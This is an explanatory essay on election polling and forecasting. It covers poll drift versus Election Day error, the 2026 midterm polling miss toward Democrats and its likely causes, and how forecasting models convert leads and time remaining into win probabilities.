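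Erikson and Wlezien distinguish between "bounces", which are reactions to campaign events that fade as voters get over them, and "bumps", which last until the election. Noise in individual polls also creates apparent shifts that later polls tend to reverse. The bumps accumulate into a slowly changing level of support that behaves like a random walk. If a party gained 2 points in September and half of that was a bounce, it should expect to lose 1 point and keep the other.

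Silver had also argued in 2010 that well-polled races behave much like a random walk, but Gelman objected in Statmodeling's *A Non-random Walk Down Campaign Street*. The random walk idea comes from the stock market, where traders who foresee a price rise buy until it has happened. No such process corrects a poll, because respondents state a preference rather than invest in a prediction. A lead like Dukakis's, which everyone expected to vanish, can therefore stay in the polls for weeks.

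The evidence for the two views conflicts less than it seems to. If polls closed 10% of the remaining gap to a predictable result each month, successive monthly changes would have a correlation of only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero with polls from 15 elections. Reversion this slow would have a large effect over six months but very little over five weeks.

### The late shift to the out-party

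Midterms follow a more regular pattern, in which the president's party usually loses ground as the election approaches, whichever way the polls moved in the previous month. In the midterm cycles from 2006 to 2022, the two parties were tied on average in late July of the year before the election, and the party out of the White House gained 6 points over the following 16 months, according to Strength In Numbers' *Democrats lead in House generic ballot polls by 2.3 points*. The 2026 cycle followed a similar course. The parties were about level soon after Trump returned to office in early 2025, and Political Wire's *Democrats Enjoy Biggest Lead Yet* (2026) reported that Democrats led by 9 points in the NBC News average by September 25, 2026.

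The forecaster expects the out-party to gain ground because the election is a midterm, and would expect this equally after a month in which the party lost ground. A series of such gains over a long period can be mistaken for momentum.

Most of the midterm shift toward the out-party is over by late September. Using the midterms from 1998 to 2022, FiftyPlusOne estimated that the out-party gains 3 points over the whole cycle, including 1.7 points from July 30 onwards. If the gain is steady after that date, about 0.6 points are left 35 days before the election. At the slower average pace of the five midterms from 2006 to 2022, about 0.4 points would be left.

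Any one election can easily depart from that average. FiftyPlusOne put the margin of error of its July estimate at about 4 points. Even if this shrinks with the square root of the time remaining, it would still be about 2.4 points at five weeks, four times the expected gain. Hot Air's *It's not normal for the president's party to gain in midterm polls* (2022), published while Democrats were gaining under a Democratic president, noted that shifts after August have gone in both directions. The rare late shifts towards the president's party came in years when that party did unusually well. In autumn 2022 the usual pattern returned, and Democrats lost their summer gains.

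To account for the shift, Silver Bulletin instead estimates the national House vote from the president's approval, the previous House result, the level of polarization and whether the election is a midterm. In early August 2026 that estimate was a Democratic win by about 8.5 points, while the site put current opinion at about 7. Two of the three versions of its forecast moved the current figure part of the way towards 8.5, by an amount that shrinks to almost nothing by Election Day. By late September the main polling averages had reached about 9, so unless the 8.5 estimate had risen since August, this method no longer gave reason to expect a further Democratic gain.

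While revising the model for 2026, Silver also found that the national picture now "locks in" earlier. He sees fewer large shifts between August and November because voters are more firmly attached to their parties. Sam Wang had noticed a similar change. In Princeton Election Consortium's *Why is the PEC polls-only forecast so stable?*, he found that the standard deviation of presidential polls within a campaign was as high as 6 points before 2004 and has been below 3 since. Wang also attributes this to polarization.

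Changes in polling may explain some of the new stability. More pollsters now adjust their samples for party or past vote, which should suppress swings caused by changes in who responds. In the Xbox data, that kind of adjustment reduced swings by more than half. Averages that move less are not necessarily more accurate.

### Why a sound forecast should not have a trend

A forecast of the result should not have a predictable trend, even though polls may have one. A forecaster with good reason to expect Democrats to gain 1.7 points by November should include those points in today's forecast. FiftyPlusOne did this in July, so its forecast was higher than its snapshot.

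The same is true of probabilities. A forecaster who gives a party a 70% chance of winning but expects to say 80% next week should say 80% now. In general,

today's probability = the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) treats martingales as the ideal for how forecasts change as an event approaches.

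The rule allows forecasts to move, as long as nobody can predict the direction. Suppose a party has a 71% chance of winning the Senate, which will rise to 82% if its lead holds for another month and fall to 60% if the lead shrinks. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 71%. Silver's forecast for Senate Democrats followed the first path in October 2026. This was consistent with the rule if he would have lowered the forecast by a similar amount had their leads shrunk.

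*Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) uses betting to explain the rule that a forecast shouldn't move in a predictable direction. If a forecaster had to trade at the published probability, anyone who could foresee a rise from 70% to 80% would buy at 70 cents and sell at 80. Taleb thought the forecasts of the 2016 presidential election had broken this rule badly. He argued that while the result is highly uncertain, a forecast should stay close to 50% and not change much even when the polls do.

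*Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019), a direct reply to Taleb, shows that probabilities satisfy the rule automatically if a forecaster derives them all from one model and updates them consistently. This is correct, but it guarantees only that the forecaster can't use that same model to foresee the revisions. If the model underestimates how much opinion can still change, its probabilities will swing too far with every new poll. Someone with a better model could then profit by betting that they will swing back, so Taleb could still be right about particular forecasts.

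Analysts usually check for such problems by testing whether a forecaster's revisions average zero and are unrelated to one another. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) gives an example of a forecaster who passes this test with a central estimate that is right at every stage but with the wrong probabilities around it. In an election, the equivalent would be a forecaster who gets the expected number of seats right every week but always publishes too narrow a range.

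A pure forecast would already include any change its maker expects. Race ratings depart from this rule more clearly, since Nathan Gonzales already expected his ratings to shift once the polls of individual races did.

### Late movement in 1980, 2016 and 2024

Voters' opinions can still change in the last weeks. In 1980 Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan held their only debate on October 28, one week before the election. Gallup's final poll had Reagan ahead by 3 points, and he won by almost 10. Because there was so little polling after the debate, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from changes in opinion and how much from polling error.

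National polls moved a lot in the last five weeks of the 2016 election, but most of the movement cancelled out. Clinton's lead was roughly 3 points in late September, rose to about 7 in mid-October and was back to about 3 on election eve. She won the national vote by 2 points. A forecast that assumed her early-October rise would continue would have been further from the result than one based on the September polls alone.

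The decline overlapped with FBI director James Comey's announcement on October 28 that the bureau was examining newly discovered emails in its investigation of Clinton. Two days later, in *A Test of the Polarization Hypothesis*, Wang (2016) welcomed the news as a test of his view that polarized voters rarely change their minds. The result doesn't show whether he was right, since her lead shrank but ended up about where it had been a month earlier.

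Tierney and Volfovsky's model lets opinion move freely in either direction, partly because it sometimes goes back and forth. They cite the swing states of 2008 and some presidential races of 2016 as cases where assuming a steady trend would be misleading.

In 2024 the polls moved toward the result but not nearly far enough. FiveThirtyEight gave Kamala Harris a 58% chance of winning in early October and considered the race a toss-up by October 18 (Morris 2024, *Trump has gained in 538's forecast*). According to *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a final average of 25 national polls still had Harris ahead by 1.6 points, but Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5. The final polls therefore missed the margin by about 3 points, even after the late movement.

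### Autumn 2026: drift or Election Day error?

The Democratic lead on the generic ballot rose during September 2026 and then stayed where it was.

| Date in 2026 | Democratic lead, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 8.1 | RealClearPolling average |
| June 22 | 4.8 | RealClearPolling average |
| July 30 | 6.4 | Silver Bulletin average |
| Around September 8 | 6.6 | Silver Bulletin average |
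| September 25 | 9 | NBC News average |
| Early October | About 9 | Silver Bulletin average |
| Last three weeks | About 9 | Generic-ballot polls, by Morris's count |
| November 3 | 14.2 | National House vote |

The total error at the five-week mark is the sum of drift and Election Day error:

result − September average = (final average − September average) + (result − final average)

14.2 − 9 = (9 − 9) + (14.2 − 9)

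The September average missed by about 5 points. Measured drift accounts for roughly none of this, and Election Day error for all of it.

That split is only approximate, because the averages come from different organisations. In early August, two versions of Silver Bulletin's average, one adjusted to likely voters and one not, were 1.5 points apart. The polls could easily have moved a point in either direction between late September and the end of the campaign. Morris's figure also covers three weeks, so it would understate any change in the last few days. Polls of the closest Senate races did move towards Democrats late in the campaign.

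In the national polls, Democrats neither added to their September gain nor lost it, so neither of Bernstein's possibilities came about. This is what one would expect on average from a random walk. Democrats' 14-point win was larger than their 9-point lead in September, but the October polls showed no continued trend toward them.

Surveys by Strength In Numbers and Verasight suggest that the polls did not miss a shift of several points in October, though this remains possible. In their September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote already favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, Morris reported, close to the final margin. In their last poll before the election, from October 13 to 19, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters in this group supported Democrats for the House. The figure was 7% in The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who actually voted. If many Republicans had changed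 sides late, The Voter Poll's figure should have been higher than 9%.

The simplest reading of Morris's data is that the people who voted in November already favoured Democrats by about 14 points five weeks earlier. If so, the September averages understated the Democratic lead by about 5 points when they were published, and another month of polling did not correct the error. However, Morris was analysing his own surveys, and he acknowledges that the comparison could miss Trump voters who had switched to Democrats and were also less willing to answer polls.

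## Can anyone tell in advance which party the polls underestimate?

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which party the polls will underestimate. Over the long run, adjusting polls for their recent errors would not have made forecasts more accurate, and in both 2022 and 2026 it would have moved them in the wrong direction. Before the 2026 election, a few analysts warned that polls might understate support for Democrats, and they had better reasons than a run of past errors. But one group of them expected an error of 1 to 2 points, and national polls missed by about 5.

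Shared error matters so much five weeks out because waiting doesn't remove it. Drift has less time to happen as the election approaches, but if pollsters are reaching too few of one party's voters in September, they are probably still doing so in November. Final polls have typically missed by nearly 3 points in one direction or the other, and a much smaller error can decide a close fight for the Senate. In mid-October 2014, Silver calculated what his model would show if the election were held that day and he knew the size of the shared error. Republicans had about a 75% chance of winning the Senate if the polls had no bias, 92% if they overstated Democrats by 1 point, and about 50% if they overstated Republicans by 1 point.

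### How the same error gets into most polls

Morris put poll response rates below 1% in *After the Dem Sweep*, an interview with the economist Paul Krugman after the 2025 elections. Pollsters make up for this by giving more weight to respondents from under-represented groups. That works only if the people who answer vote like similar people who don't answer.

After the 2016 election, an AAPOR task force found that less-educated voters had been less likely to respond, and that state polls would have been much more accurate if they had weighted by education. Many pollsters then started weighting by education, but in 2020 the polls overstated Joe Biden's support. That year's task force found some evidence that Trump's supporters had been slightly less willing to respond, which weighting by education can't fix.

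Many pollsters now also weight by past vote to make up for Republicans missing from their samples. They ask people how they voted in the last presidential election and adjust the sample until the answers match the real result. Nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote, according to a Pew analysis cited in the Axios article *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026).

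Weighting by past vote can itself cause error when people deny casting a vote they regret. Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate* (October 2026) reported Morris's warning that some people who had voted for Trump in 2024 now said they hadn't.

Suppose that 100 people will vote in a midterm. Two years earlier, 40 of them voted for Trump, 40 voted for Harris and 20 didn't vote. The Harris voters all still back the Democrats, the non-voters split evenly, and four of the Trump voters have switched to the Democrats, who therefore lead 54 to 46. Two of those four tell pollsters that they didn't vote in 2024. A perfectly representative poll would then find 38 people who say they voted for Trump, 36 of whom still back the Republicans, and 22 who say they didn't vote. If the pollster weights these two groups to count as 40 and 20 people, the Democratic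 lead in the poll falls from 8 points to 6.

In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting estimated before the election that this effect was making a typical generic-ballot poll understate Democrats by about 2 points, or by 1 point on more cautious assumptions. They work for State Navigate, which polls state elections, and Morris sat on its polling committee. They cite surveys in several countries that interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that people's memories of a past vote drift towards their current preference. In the American data, people who changed their answer usually claimed not to have voted or to have backed a third party, and they tended to have weak ties to either major party.

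Pollsters also have to estimate who will vote. Some ask people how certain they are to vote, and others rely more on whether they voted in earlier elections. In 2010 Republicans did about 6 points better among likely voters than among registered voters in the average poll, so a mistaken likely-voter model can cause a large error. Likely-voter polls usually lean more Republican than polls of registered voters, though this reversed in 2026. Morris (2026), in *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms*, attributed the usual lean to Democrats' strength among young and non-white people, who vote less regularly.

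Voters who decide late can also push the result away from the polls in many races at once, but polls taken five weeks before the election don't yet show their final choices. In 2016, voters who decided very late tended to choose Trump. Talking Points Memo's *Why Current Polling Averages May, in Fact, Understate Democratic Support* argued in October 2026 that late deciders could help Democrats do better than the polls suggested this time.

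### Correcting polls by their past misses

By 2026 there was an obvious case for adjusting polls toward Republicans. Polls had underestimated Trump in three presidential elections in a row, and if his supporters avoid pollsters, the same error might well happen again. The Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini calculated that August polls of Senate races in the previous four elections had overstated Democrats by about 6 points on average. About 70% of the individual polls had overstated Democrats.

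Morris responded in August 2026 with a test covering 14 elections since 1998:

1. He took every general-election poll released by August 31 of each election year and calculated a 45-day average for each competitive Senate race.
2. He compared those averages with the November results to find the year's average bias.
3. He averaged the bias of the four previous elections and checked how well it predicted the new one.
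4. He corrected each year's polls by that past bias and compared the errors with those of the uncorrected polls. He also did this with polls from just before Election Day.

Past bias correctly predicted which party the polls would underestimate in 10 of the 14 elections, but it missed the size of the bias by 2.5 points on average. In 2014 the four previous elections suggested that polls would understate Democrats by 2 points, but that August's polls overstated them by 7. In 2016 past elections suggested almost no bias, but the August polls were off by nearly 6 points.

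Each point of past bias was followed, on average, by 0.57 points of bias in the next election. The standard error is 0.38, so Morris couldn't distinguish this figure from zero. But with so few elections, he also couldn't rule out that past bias carries over in full. The test is therefore weak evidence that polling errors repeat, but it doesn't show that they are random from one election to the next.

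Correcting the August polls would have improved them in 9 of the 14 elections, but correcting the final polls would have made them worse in 10. A correction that was as likely to help as to hurt would hurt in at least 10 of 14 elections about 9% of the time, so this isn't proof that correcting late polls does harm, though it offers no support for doing so.

Five weeks before the election falls between Morris's two dates and is probably more like the later one. Part of the August pattern came from polls of adults or registered voters, which overstated support for Democrats in those years. By October, most pollsters have switched to likely voters.

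Correcting polls for past errors can make them less accurate, as it would have in 2022. The previous four elections suggested that Senate polls would overstate Democrats by 3 points, but the polls understated them by 3. Subtracting 3 points from every Democrat's polling would have increased the error in all eight key Senate races. It would also have put Republicans ahead in four races where the Democrat led in the polls.

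Morris also tested RealClearPolitics' correction from that year on Senate elections since 2002, and found that it would have made the averages more biased in seven of the ten elections. It would have helped in 2010 and 2020, and barely helped in 2012. A forecaster who applies one correction to every race also risks getting all the close races wrong at once, which matters most when predicting control of a chamber.

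The correction would have failed again in 2026. Subtracting Ruffini's 6 points from the September average in Texas would have put the Republican ahead, but the Democrat won by 12.

### The same argument in October 2014

Wang (2014), in *The Problem With Polls, or…Are Senate Democrats Really Doomed?*, calculated that Democratic candidates had beaten the median poll in their states by an average of 2.7 to 3.7 points in 2010 and 2012. In 2014, an error of only 1.3 points in the same direction would have erased the Republicans' edge in the contest for the Senate, so another error as large as those in 2010 and 2012 would have kept Democrats in control.

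Wang didn't correct the polls, because he would have needed to know why they had gone wrong before. He still assumed they had no average bias and called his published probability "a fairly soft number".

Silver found that Senate polls since 1990 had an average bias of only 0.4 points towards Republicans and a median bias of zero, and that the direction in one election didn't help predict the next. He warned that pollsters who try to fix their last error may overcompensate. Wang objected that Silver should have used only close races, because polls tend to understate the winner's margin in lopsided ones. Wang also noticed that errors had been much larger in midterms than in presidential years. This suggested that a large miss was quite possible, but it didn't indicate which party the miss would help.

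One reader who commented on Wang's post noticed in Silver's figures that, under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, the polls had overstated Democrats in the president's first midterm and Republicans in the second. If the same pattern held in Barack Obama's second midterm, the 2014 polls would overstate Republicans by about 7 points. Another reader replied that pollsters had probably already adjusted for their earlier error.

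The polls overstated support for Democrats, and Republicans gained nine seats. Wang and Silver were both right not to correct for the previous elections, because doing so would have made their forecasts worse. The reader's pattern fitted four midterms but failed in the next one.

### How large was the miss in 2026?

In 2026 Democrats beat their polling averages from the last three weeks by 3.5 points on average, according to Morris. By his count, this was the first time since 2012 that polls underestimated Democrats overall, although they also did so in the key Senate races of 2022. The largest misses in Senate races were almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. Morris usually treats an error of a couple of points as possible noise, but he concluded that something systematic had gone wrong because so many pollsters erred in the same direction in nearly every state.

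In Pew's first assessment, *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) also concluded that the polls had generally understated the Democrats' advantage, although they had correctly shown the election moving towards Democrats. He compared three sets of polling averages with the vote counts in 27 races for senator and governor and with an estimate of the national House vote. Keeter had reached the same conclusion on November 6, while many votes were still uncounted.

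Some pollsters came much closer than the averages. AtlasIntel's final national poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. In *National Polls Missed a Massive Blue Wave All Cycle. Why?*, Mitchell (2026) reported that his final poll had them ahead by 13 points, after earlier leads of 11, 9 and 12.

Readers would have found it hard to know which pollsters to believe. In *The tortured pollsters department*, the journalist Eric Garcia (2026) recalls that AtlasIntel had Roy Cooper ahead by 15 points in North Carolina the day before the election. Garcia thought polls were underestimating Democrats, but he discarded that one because AtlasIntel's record was uneven. Cooper won by more than 19 points.

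### What caused it?

Morris thinks most pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrongly about which of them would vote. His main evidence is a comparison between his own surveys and The Voter Poll, a large survey of people who actually voted. He looked at the respondents who told his pollsters they would definitely vote.

| | Definite voters in Morris's surveys | Actual voters in The Voter Poll |
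|---|---|---|
| How the group had voted in 2024 | Harris by 5.2 points | Harris by about 5 points |
| Trump voters' choice for the House | 9% Democratic, 89% Republican | 7% Democratic, 91% Republican |
| Harris voters' choice for the House | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican |
| 2024 non-voters' choice for the House | 70% Democratic, 22% Republican | 71% Democratic, 25% Republican |

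If Democrats had been missing from the samples, Morris's definite voters should have looked more Republican than the real electorate, but they didn't. He also found that the likely-voter models that relied most on past voting seemed to have done worst. That makes sense if many people who hadn't voted in 2024 turned out this time, because they strongly favoured Democrats and these models would have given them little weight. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) also points to a surge of new and infrequent voters.

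This comparison is good evidence about Morris's surveys but weaker evidence about other pollsters' surveys, because his final poll, which had Democrats ahead by 12 points, was already closer than most. The comparison also can't detect every kind of missing voter, as he acknowledges, and The Voter Poll is itself a survey. It doesn't show that pollsters should always trust people who say they will definitely vote, and Morris makes that claim only for 2026.

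Rothschild of Axios suggested instead that pollsters might have overcorrected for their earlier underestimates of Trump. Keeter notes that Democratic supporters were more likely to take pre-election surveys in 2026, which would make an unweighted poll look too Democratic. But Democrats were also more likely to vote, so a pollster who weighted the sample to look like the voters of 2024 would have removed a real Democratic advantage.

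The figures in *Total Recall Bias* suggest that many pollsters came close to doing this. Among polls released since September that published how their respondents had voted in 2024, the average sample was only 2.2 points more Democratic than the 2024 result. The people who voted in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5 points in 2024, when Trump won by 1.5, so they were about 6.5 points more Democratic than that result. The polls' electorates were thus about 4 points too Republican. Since nearly everyone who voted in both elections stayed with the same party, this error alone would reduce the Democratic lead in the polls by a little under 4 points, which is most of the 5-point national miss. This is a rough estimate, because only about half of polls published their respondents' 2024 vote, and those that did include state polls.

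That estimate fits both Morris's explanation and Rothschild's. A pollster could have produced such an electorate with a poor likely-voter model or by weighting likely voters directly to the 2024 result. Morris's surveys show that weighting by past vote needn't cause the error. He weighted all adults to match the 2024 result, and those who said they would definitely vote still favoured Democrats by slightly more than the final margin. He and Nir still defend weighting by past vote.

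In *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (2026), the British polling analyst Peter Kellner blames the polls' samples for their error. He compared pre-election polls with a New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters. The polls that published age breakdowns had Democrats ahead by about 20 points among voters under 30, but the lead was 41 points in the Times analysis. Kellner attributes about half of the national error to this gap, which is right if under-30s made up about 12% of voters. He attributes most of the rest to Black and Asian voters. Democrats led by 80 points among Black voters in the Times analysis but by about 65 in the polls, and by 30 points among Asian voters in the Times analysis but by about 20 in the polls.

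Kellner's account would help explain why the polls did so badly in Texas and the Carolinas, which have large Hispanic or Black populations. It doesn't explain New Hampshire, one of the whitest states, where the mid-September average missed by nearly 10 points. Many young voters are also Black or Asian, so his two groups overlap and he may have counted part of the error twice.

Kellner and Morris could both be partly right. Young and non-white people vote less regularly, so a likely-voter model could have removed the most Democratic of them even from a good sample. To find out, researchers would need to check which of the respondents screened out by pollsters voted.

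Late deciders are the least likely explanation for the national miss, because Morris's definite voters already favoured Democrats by about 15 points in September and October. Late deciders may still have mattered in states where many voters were undecided.

### A great night or one of the worst?

On November 4 Rothschild reported that polls had missed by more than in 2016. The next day the Guardian reported a "great night", in a story that Political Wire relayed. Rothschild was judging the margin. The final Silver Bulletin average had Democrats ahead by 8.9 points, and on November 4 they were on course to win by about 13. The Guardian's experts were judging whether polls had foreseen the wave. The miss didn't count against the polls on that test, because they had underestimated the party that was expected to win. By Election Day, every forecast that Morris tracked gave Democrats at least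 an 84% chance of winning the House.

Analysts who judged the margins still disagreed about how bad the miss was:

| Account | What it judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rothschild | National polls against the House vote | Similar to 2020, larger than 2016 and 2024 |
| Kellner | National polls against the House vote | Largest miss this century |
| Morris | Polls for all offices | Fourth-largest since 1998, after 2020, 1998 and 2016 |
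| Keeter | Polls in 27 races and the House vote | Right direction, Democratic advantage too small |

The choice of races explains much of this. The national polls of 2016 were fairly accurate and the worst errors were in state polls, so 2026 looks worse when only national polls are compared. Rothschild acknowledged that comparisons with presidential years are imperfect.

The slow count mattered too. Rothschild's gap of about 4 points had grown to more than 5 by December, when Democrats led by 14.2.

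Pollsters disagreed about how well the polls had done. Lakshya Jain, a pollster quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026), rejected his colleagues' claims of vindication. He cited data from the political scientist Matt Grossmann suggesting that the miss was larger than in 2016 and close to that of 2020. Morris and Nir thought that many critics were exaggerating, especially those who called it the worst performance ever. Potts, in *The polls and projections were right* (2026), judged them "mostly" right.

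### Was Morris's September warning a method?

Seven weeks before the election, Morris argued that the polls might be underestimating Democrats because of how pollsters were making their samples politically representative. He repeated the argument two days later in *The blue wave is getting bigger* (Morris, 2026). The prevailing fear was that the polls were overestimating Democrats. Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026), recalled that Democratic voters saw their party's lead and braced for another disappointment like 2016 or 2024.

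Morris had a reason for his prediction that applied to the polls of 2026 in particular and had held in an earlier election. After the 2025 elections, he told Krugman that pollsters who weighted to the 2024 electorate had underestimated Democrats more than other pollsters had. State Navigate found the same problem in that year's election for governor of Virginia. In the polls that reported how respondents had voted in 2024, their votes matched the state's 2024 result on average, but the people who turned out in 2025 were about 6 points more Democratic than that result.

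But he said only that the polls might be wrong in this direction, which gave forecasters little to calculate with, and he later admitted that he hadn't expected to be "quite this right". After the election, he mainly blamed likely-voter models, which overlap with the problem he had described but aren't the same. Others reached the same conclusion for different reasons (Talking Points Memo pointed to late deciders), so the result can't confirm all of their arguments. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warned of unusual problems such as fake respondents, which gave reason to expect larger errors but not errors in favour of one party.

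The warning was therefore a well-reasoned prediction that came true once, but it is not yet a method. To make it one, a forecaster could compare the past vote of each poll's respondents with the past vote of the people expected to turn out, and adjust the poll by the difference. About half of the polls in September and October 2026 published their respondents' past vote. The forecaster would also have to estimate who will vote, and most pollsters seem to have got that wrong.

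## How do forecasters turn a lead and the weeks left into a probability?

A forecaster estimates the final margin, works out how far that estimate could be from the result, and calculates how often the leader would still win. With typical errors, a candidate expected to win by 5 points has about an 84% chance of winning five weeks before the election. To forecast a whole chamber, the forecaster must also estimate how strongly errors in different races are correlated, and this estimate can change the probability more than the leads do.

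Two models from 2026 show the full calculation. Silver Bulletin's congressional model is FLIPR, short for Forecast with Leading Indicators, Polls and (Expert) Ratings. Some of its code dates from Nate Silver's first midterm forecast in 2010. FiftyPlusOne launched its model in August 2026. Both sites follow much the same steps but make different choices along the way.

### Averaging the polls

Both forecasters begin with a polling average for each race. FiftyPlusOne uses polls from the past 90 days and cuts each poll's weight by about 3% per day early in the campaign and 14% per day in the last two weeks. A three-week-old poll counts for about half as much as a new one at the slower rate, and about 4% as much at the faster rate.

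Forecasters also adjust old polls for changes in national opinion. If Democrats have gained 2 points of vote share on the generic ballot since a poll, FiftyPlusOne adds 2 points to the Democrat's share in that poll and takes 2 from the Republican's. Silver Bulletin applies only part of the national change because it found that this works better than a full correction. The size of the correction matters most in states that pollsters rarely survey. If the last poll of a race had the Republican ahead by 2 points and the national margin has since moved 2 points towards Democrats, a full correction would make the race a tie, while a half correction would leave the Republican ahead by 1.

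Next comes the house effect, a pollster's consistent lean relative to other pollsters. A lean measured from a few polls could be chance, so FiftyPlusOne keeps only part of it:

lean removed = measured lean × n / (n + 5), where n is the firm's number of polls

If a firm's polls are 4 points better for Democrats than everyone else's, FiftyPlusOne removes 2 points of that lean when the firm has published five polls and about 3.6 when it has published 50. It measures the lean mainly across all the races the firm has polled that year. Morris says this is why the model gave Democrats high chances in the Senate when he ran it on the 2022 election.

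House-effect corrections only adjust pollsters relative to one another, so if every firm understates Democrats by 5 points, the corrections remove none of that error.

### Blending in fundamentals and ratings

Forecasters combine the polling average with other estimates of the result, giving more weight to those that have been more reliable. In the simplest version, they weight each estimate in proportion to 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error.

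Suppose the polls put a Democrat ahead by 5 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the fundamentals imply a lead of 1 point with a standard deviation of 6. The polls get 69% of the weight, and the blended lead is 3.8 points. If the race had only one poll and the polling estimate had a standard deviation of 7, the polls would get 42% of the weight and the blended lead would be 2.7 points.

FiftyPlusOne applies this idea by weighting its polling, fundamentals and ratings models according to the errors they made in elections they had not been fitted to. Polls gain weight as the election approaches because opinion has less time to change after they are taken. Four months out, fundamentals have the most weight in both chambers. By Election Day polls do, especially in the Senate, where there are far more polls per race. A forecast made five weeks out uses weights between these two sets.

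FiftyPlusOne's fundamentals model uses the seat's partisan lean, incumbency, the candidates' experience in office, their fundraising, and how far an incumbent has previously run ahead of their party. Partisan lean accounts for most of the prediction. Experience counts for much less. In a Senate race, the model starts a sitting governor about 2.5 points ahead of a first-time candidate. FiftyPlusOne lets each factor's weight change between elections, because a factor that mattered a lot in one year can matter less in another.

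Silver Bulletin deals with the same problem by calculating the fundamentals twice. Its "simple" version uses only the generic ballot and partisan lean, while its "fancy" version adds incumbency, fundraising, experience, scandals and other candidate details. The simple version now gets almost half the weight in many congressional races, so candidates' qualities count for roughly half as much as they did on average since 1990. When the two versions disagree, Silver Bulletin relies less on fundamentals and treats the race as more uncertain. Troy Jackson in Maine and Darline Graham in South Carolina became candidates too late to have filed fundraising reports, so the model estimates what they would have raised instead of entering zero.

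Silver Bulletin adds expert ratings last. It converts each label into a margin, corrects that margin for the raters' caution about the national environment, and gives it about one sixth of the weight in a congressional race that has polls. For example, if "lean Democratic" means a 6-point lead and the correction adds 5 points, the rating becomes an 11-point lead. Blending that with a 5-point lead from the polls and fundamentals gives a 6-point lead. In recent elections, the ratings have typically helped Silver's models call only one or two more races correctly out of about 500.

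The choice of inputs had a modest effect on the Senate forecast in September 2026. Goddard (2026) reported in *Expert Ratings Are Ignoring Signs of a Blue Wave* on September 20 that the three versions of FLIPR gave Democrats a 63% to 69% chance, with 65% in the version that includes ratings. Forecasts from different organisations varied much more, with Silver and Decision Desk HQ 17 points apart in the list Political Wire published two weeks later. The three versions of FLIPR share most of their methods, so their close agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy.

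Forecasters then add any change they expect by Election Day. Five weeks before a midterm, they usually expect the party that doesn't hold the presidency to gain about half a point. FLIPR's polls-only version leaves this out and allows for more uncertainty instead.

### From an expected lead to a chance of winning

A forecaster now has an expected lead and needs to know how often a lead of that size disappears. If the possible errors follow a bell curve, the formula is

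chance of winning = Φ(expected lead / √(drift variance + Election Day variance))

Φ(x) (phi of x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. A candidate whose expected lead equals one standard deviation therefore wins 84% of the time.

If opinion moves by a small random amount each day, some of the movements cancel out, so drift grows with the square root of the time left. Four times as many days produce only twice as much drift. FiftyPlusOne starts from the size of its past errors on election eve and increases its uncertainty with the square root of the days left.

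Here is an illustrative calculation for a 5-point lead, with drift of 0.5 points per square-root day and an Election Day standard deviation of 4 points:

1. Over 35 days, drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √35, or about 3 points.
2. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points.
3. The lead divided by the total is 1, and Φ(1) is 84%.

On election eve no drift remains. The same lead is then 1.25 standard deviations, and the chance of winning is 89%. With the same assumptions, other leads and dates give these chances:

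| Expected lead | 100 days left | 35 days left | 14 days left | Election eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% | 58% | 59% | 60% |
| 3 points | 68% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| 5 points | 78% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| 10 points | 94% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

A lead that holds for the last five weeks becomes only slightly more certain, because the formula adds the squares of the standard deviations. Drift of 3 points raises the total standard deviation only from 4 to 5. Halving the drift in the example would raise the chance at five weeks from 84% to 88%, but increasing the Election Day standard deviation from 4 to 6 would lower it to 77%. Misjudging how wrong the polls can be on Election Day will therefore usually distort the probability more than misjudging how much voters' preferences will shift.

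A total standard deviation of 5 points is reasonable for a well-polled state. Branstetter and colleagues recorded an average miss of 4.1 points in swing states a month out, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 on a bell curve. In Trende's count of Senate races, 86% of candidates with 5-point leads won, which corresponds to about 4.6.

In Silver Bulletin's example, a candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% if it is 10. These are 95% margins of error, about twice the standard deviation, so they correspond to standard deviations of about 2.6 and 5.1 points. Silver suggests that the 5-point margin may fit a well-polled race on election eve in stable conditions. That looks optimistic for polls alone. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a 4.2-point error in the final polls of Senate races, which implies a standard deviation of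 about 5 points and puts a 3-point lead closer to 72% even on the last day. Fundamentals can reduce the error, but they would have to roughly halve it to justify the 5-point margin.

Forecasters vary the standard deviation by race. Both models increase it where polls are scarce or where polls and fundamentals disagree, and FLIPR also increases it where many voters are undecided. The 2026 results support FLIPR's additional adjustment, since the September averages had the largest errors in the states with the most uncommitted voters.

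Small differences in the expected lead can produce large differences in the published probability. With a standard deviation of 5 points, Silver's 71% for a Democratic Senate corresponds to a lead of 2.8 points and Decision Desk HQ's 54% to a lead of 0.5. The two forecasts may therefore have differed by only about 2 points on the seats that would decide control.

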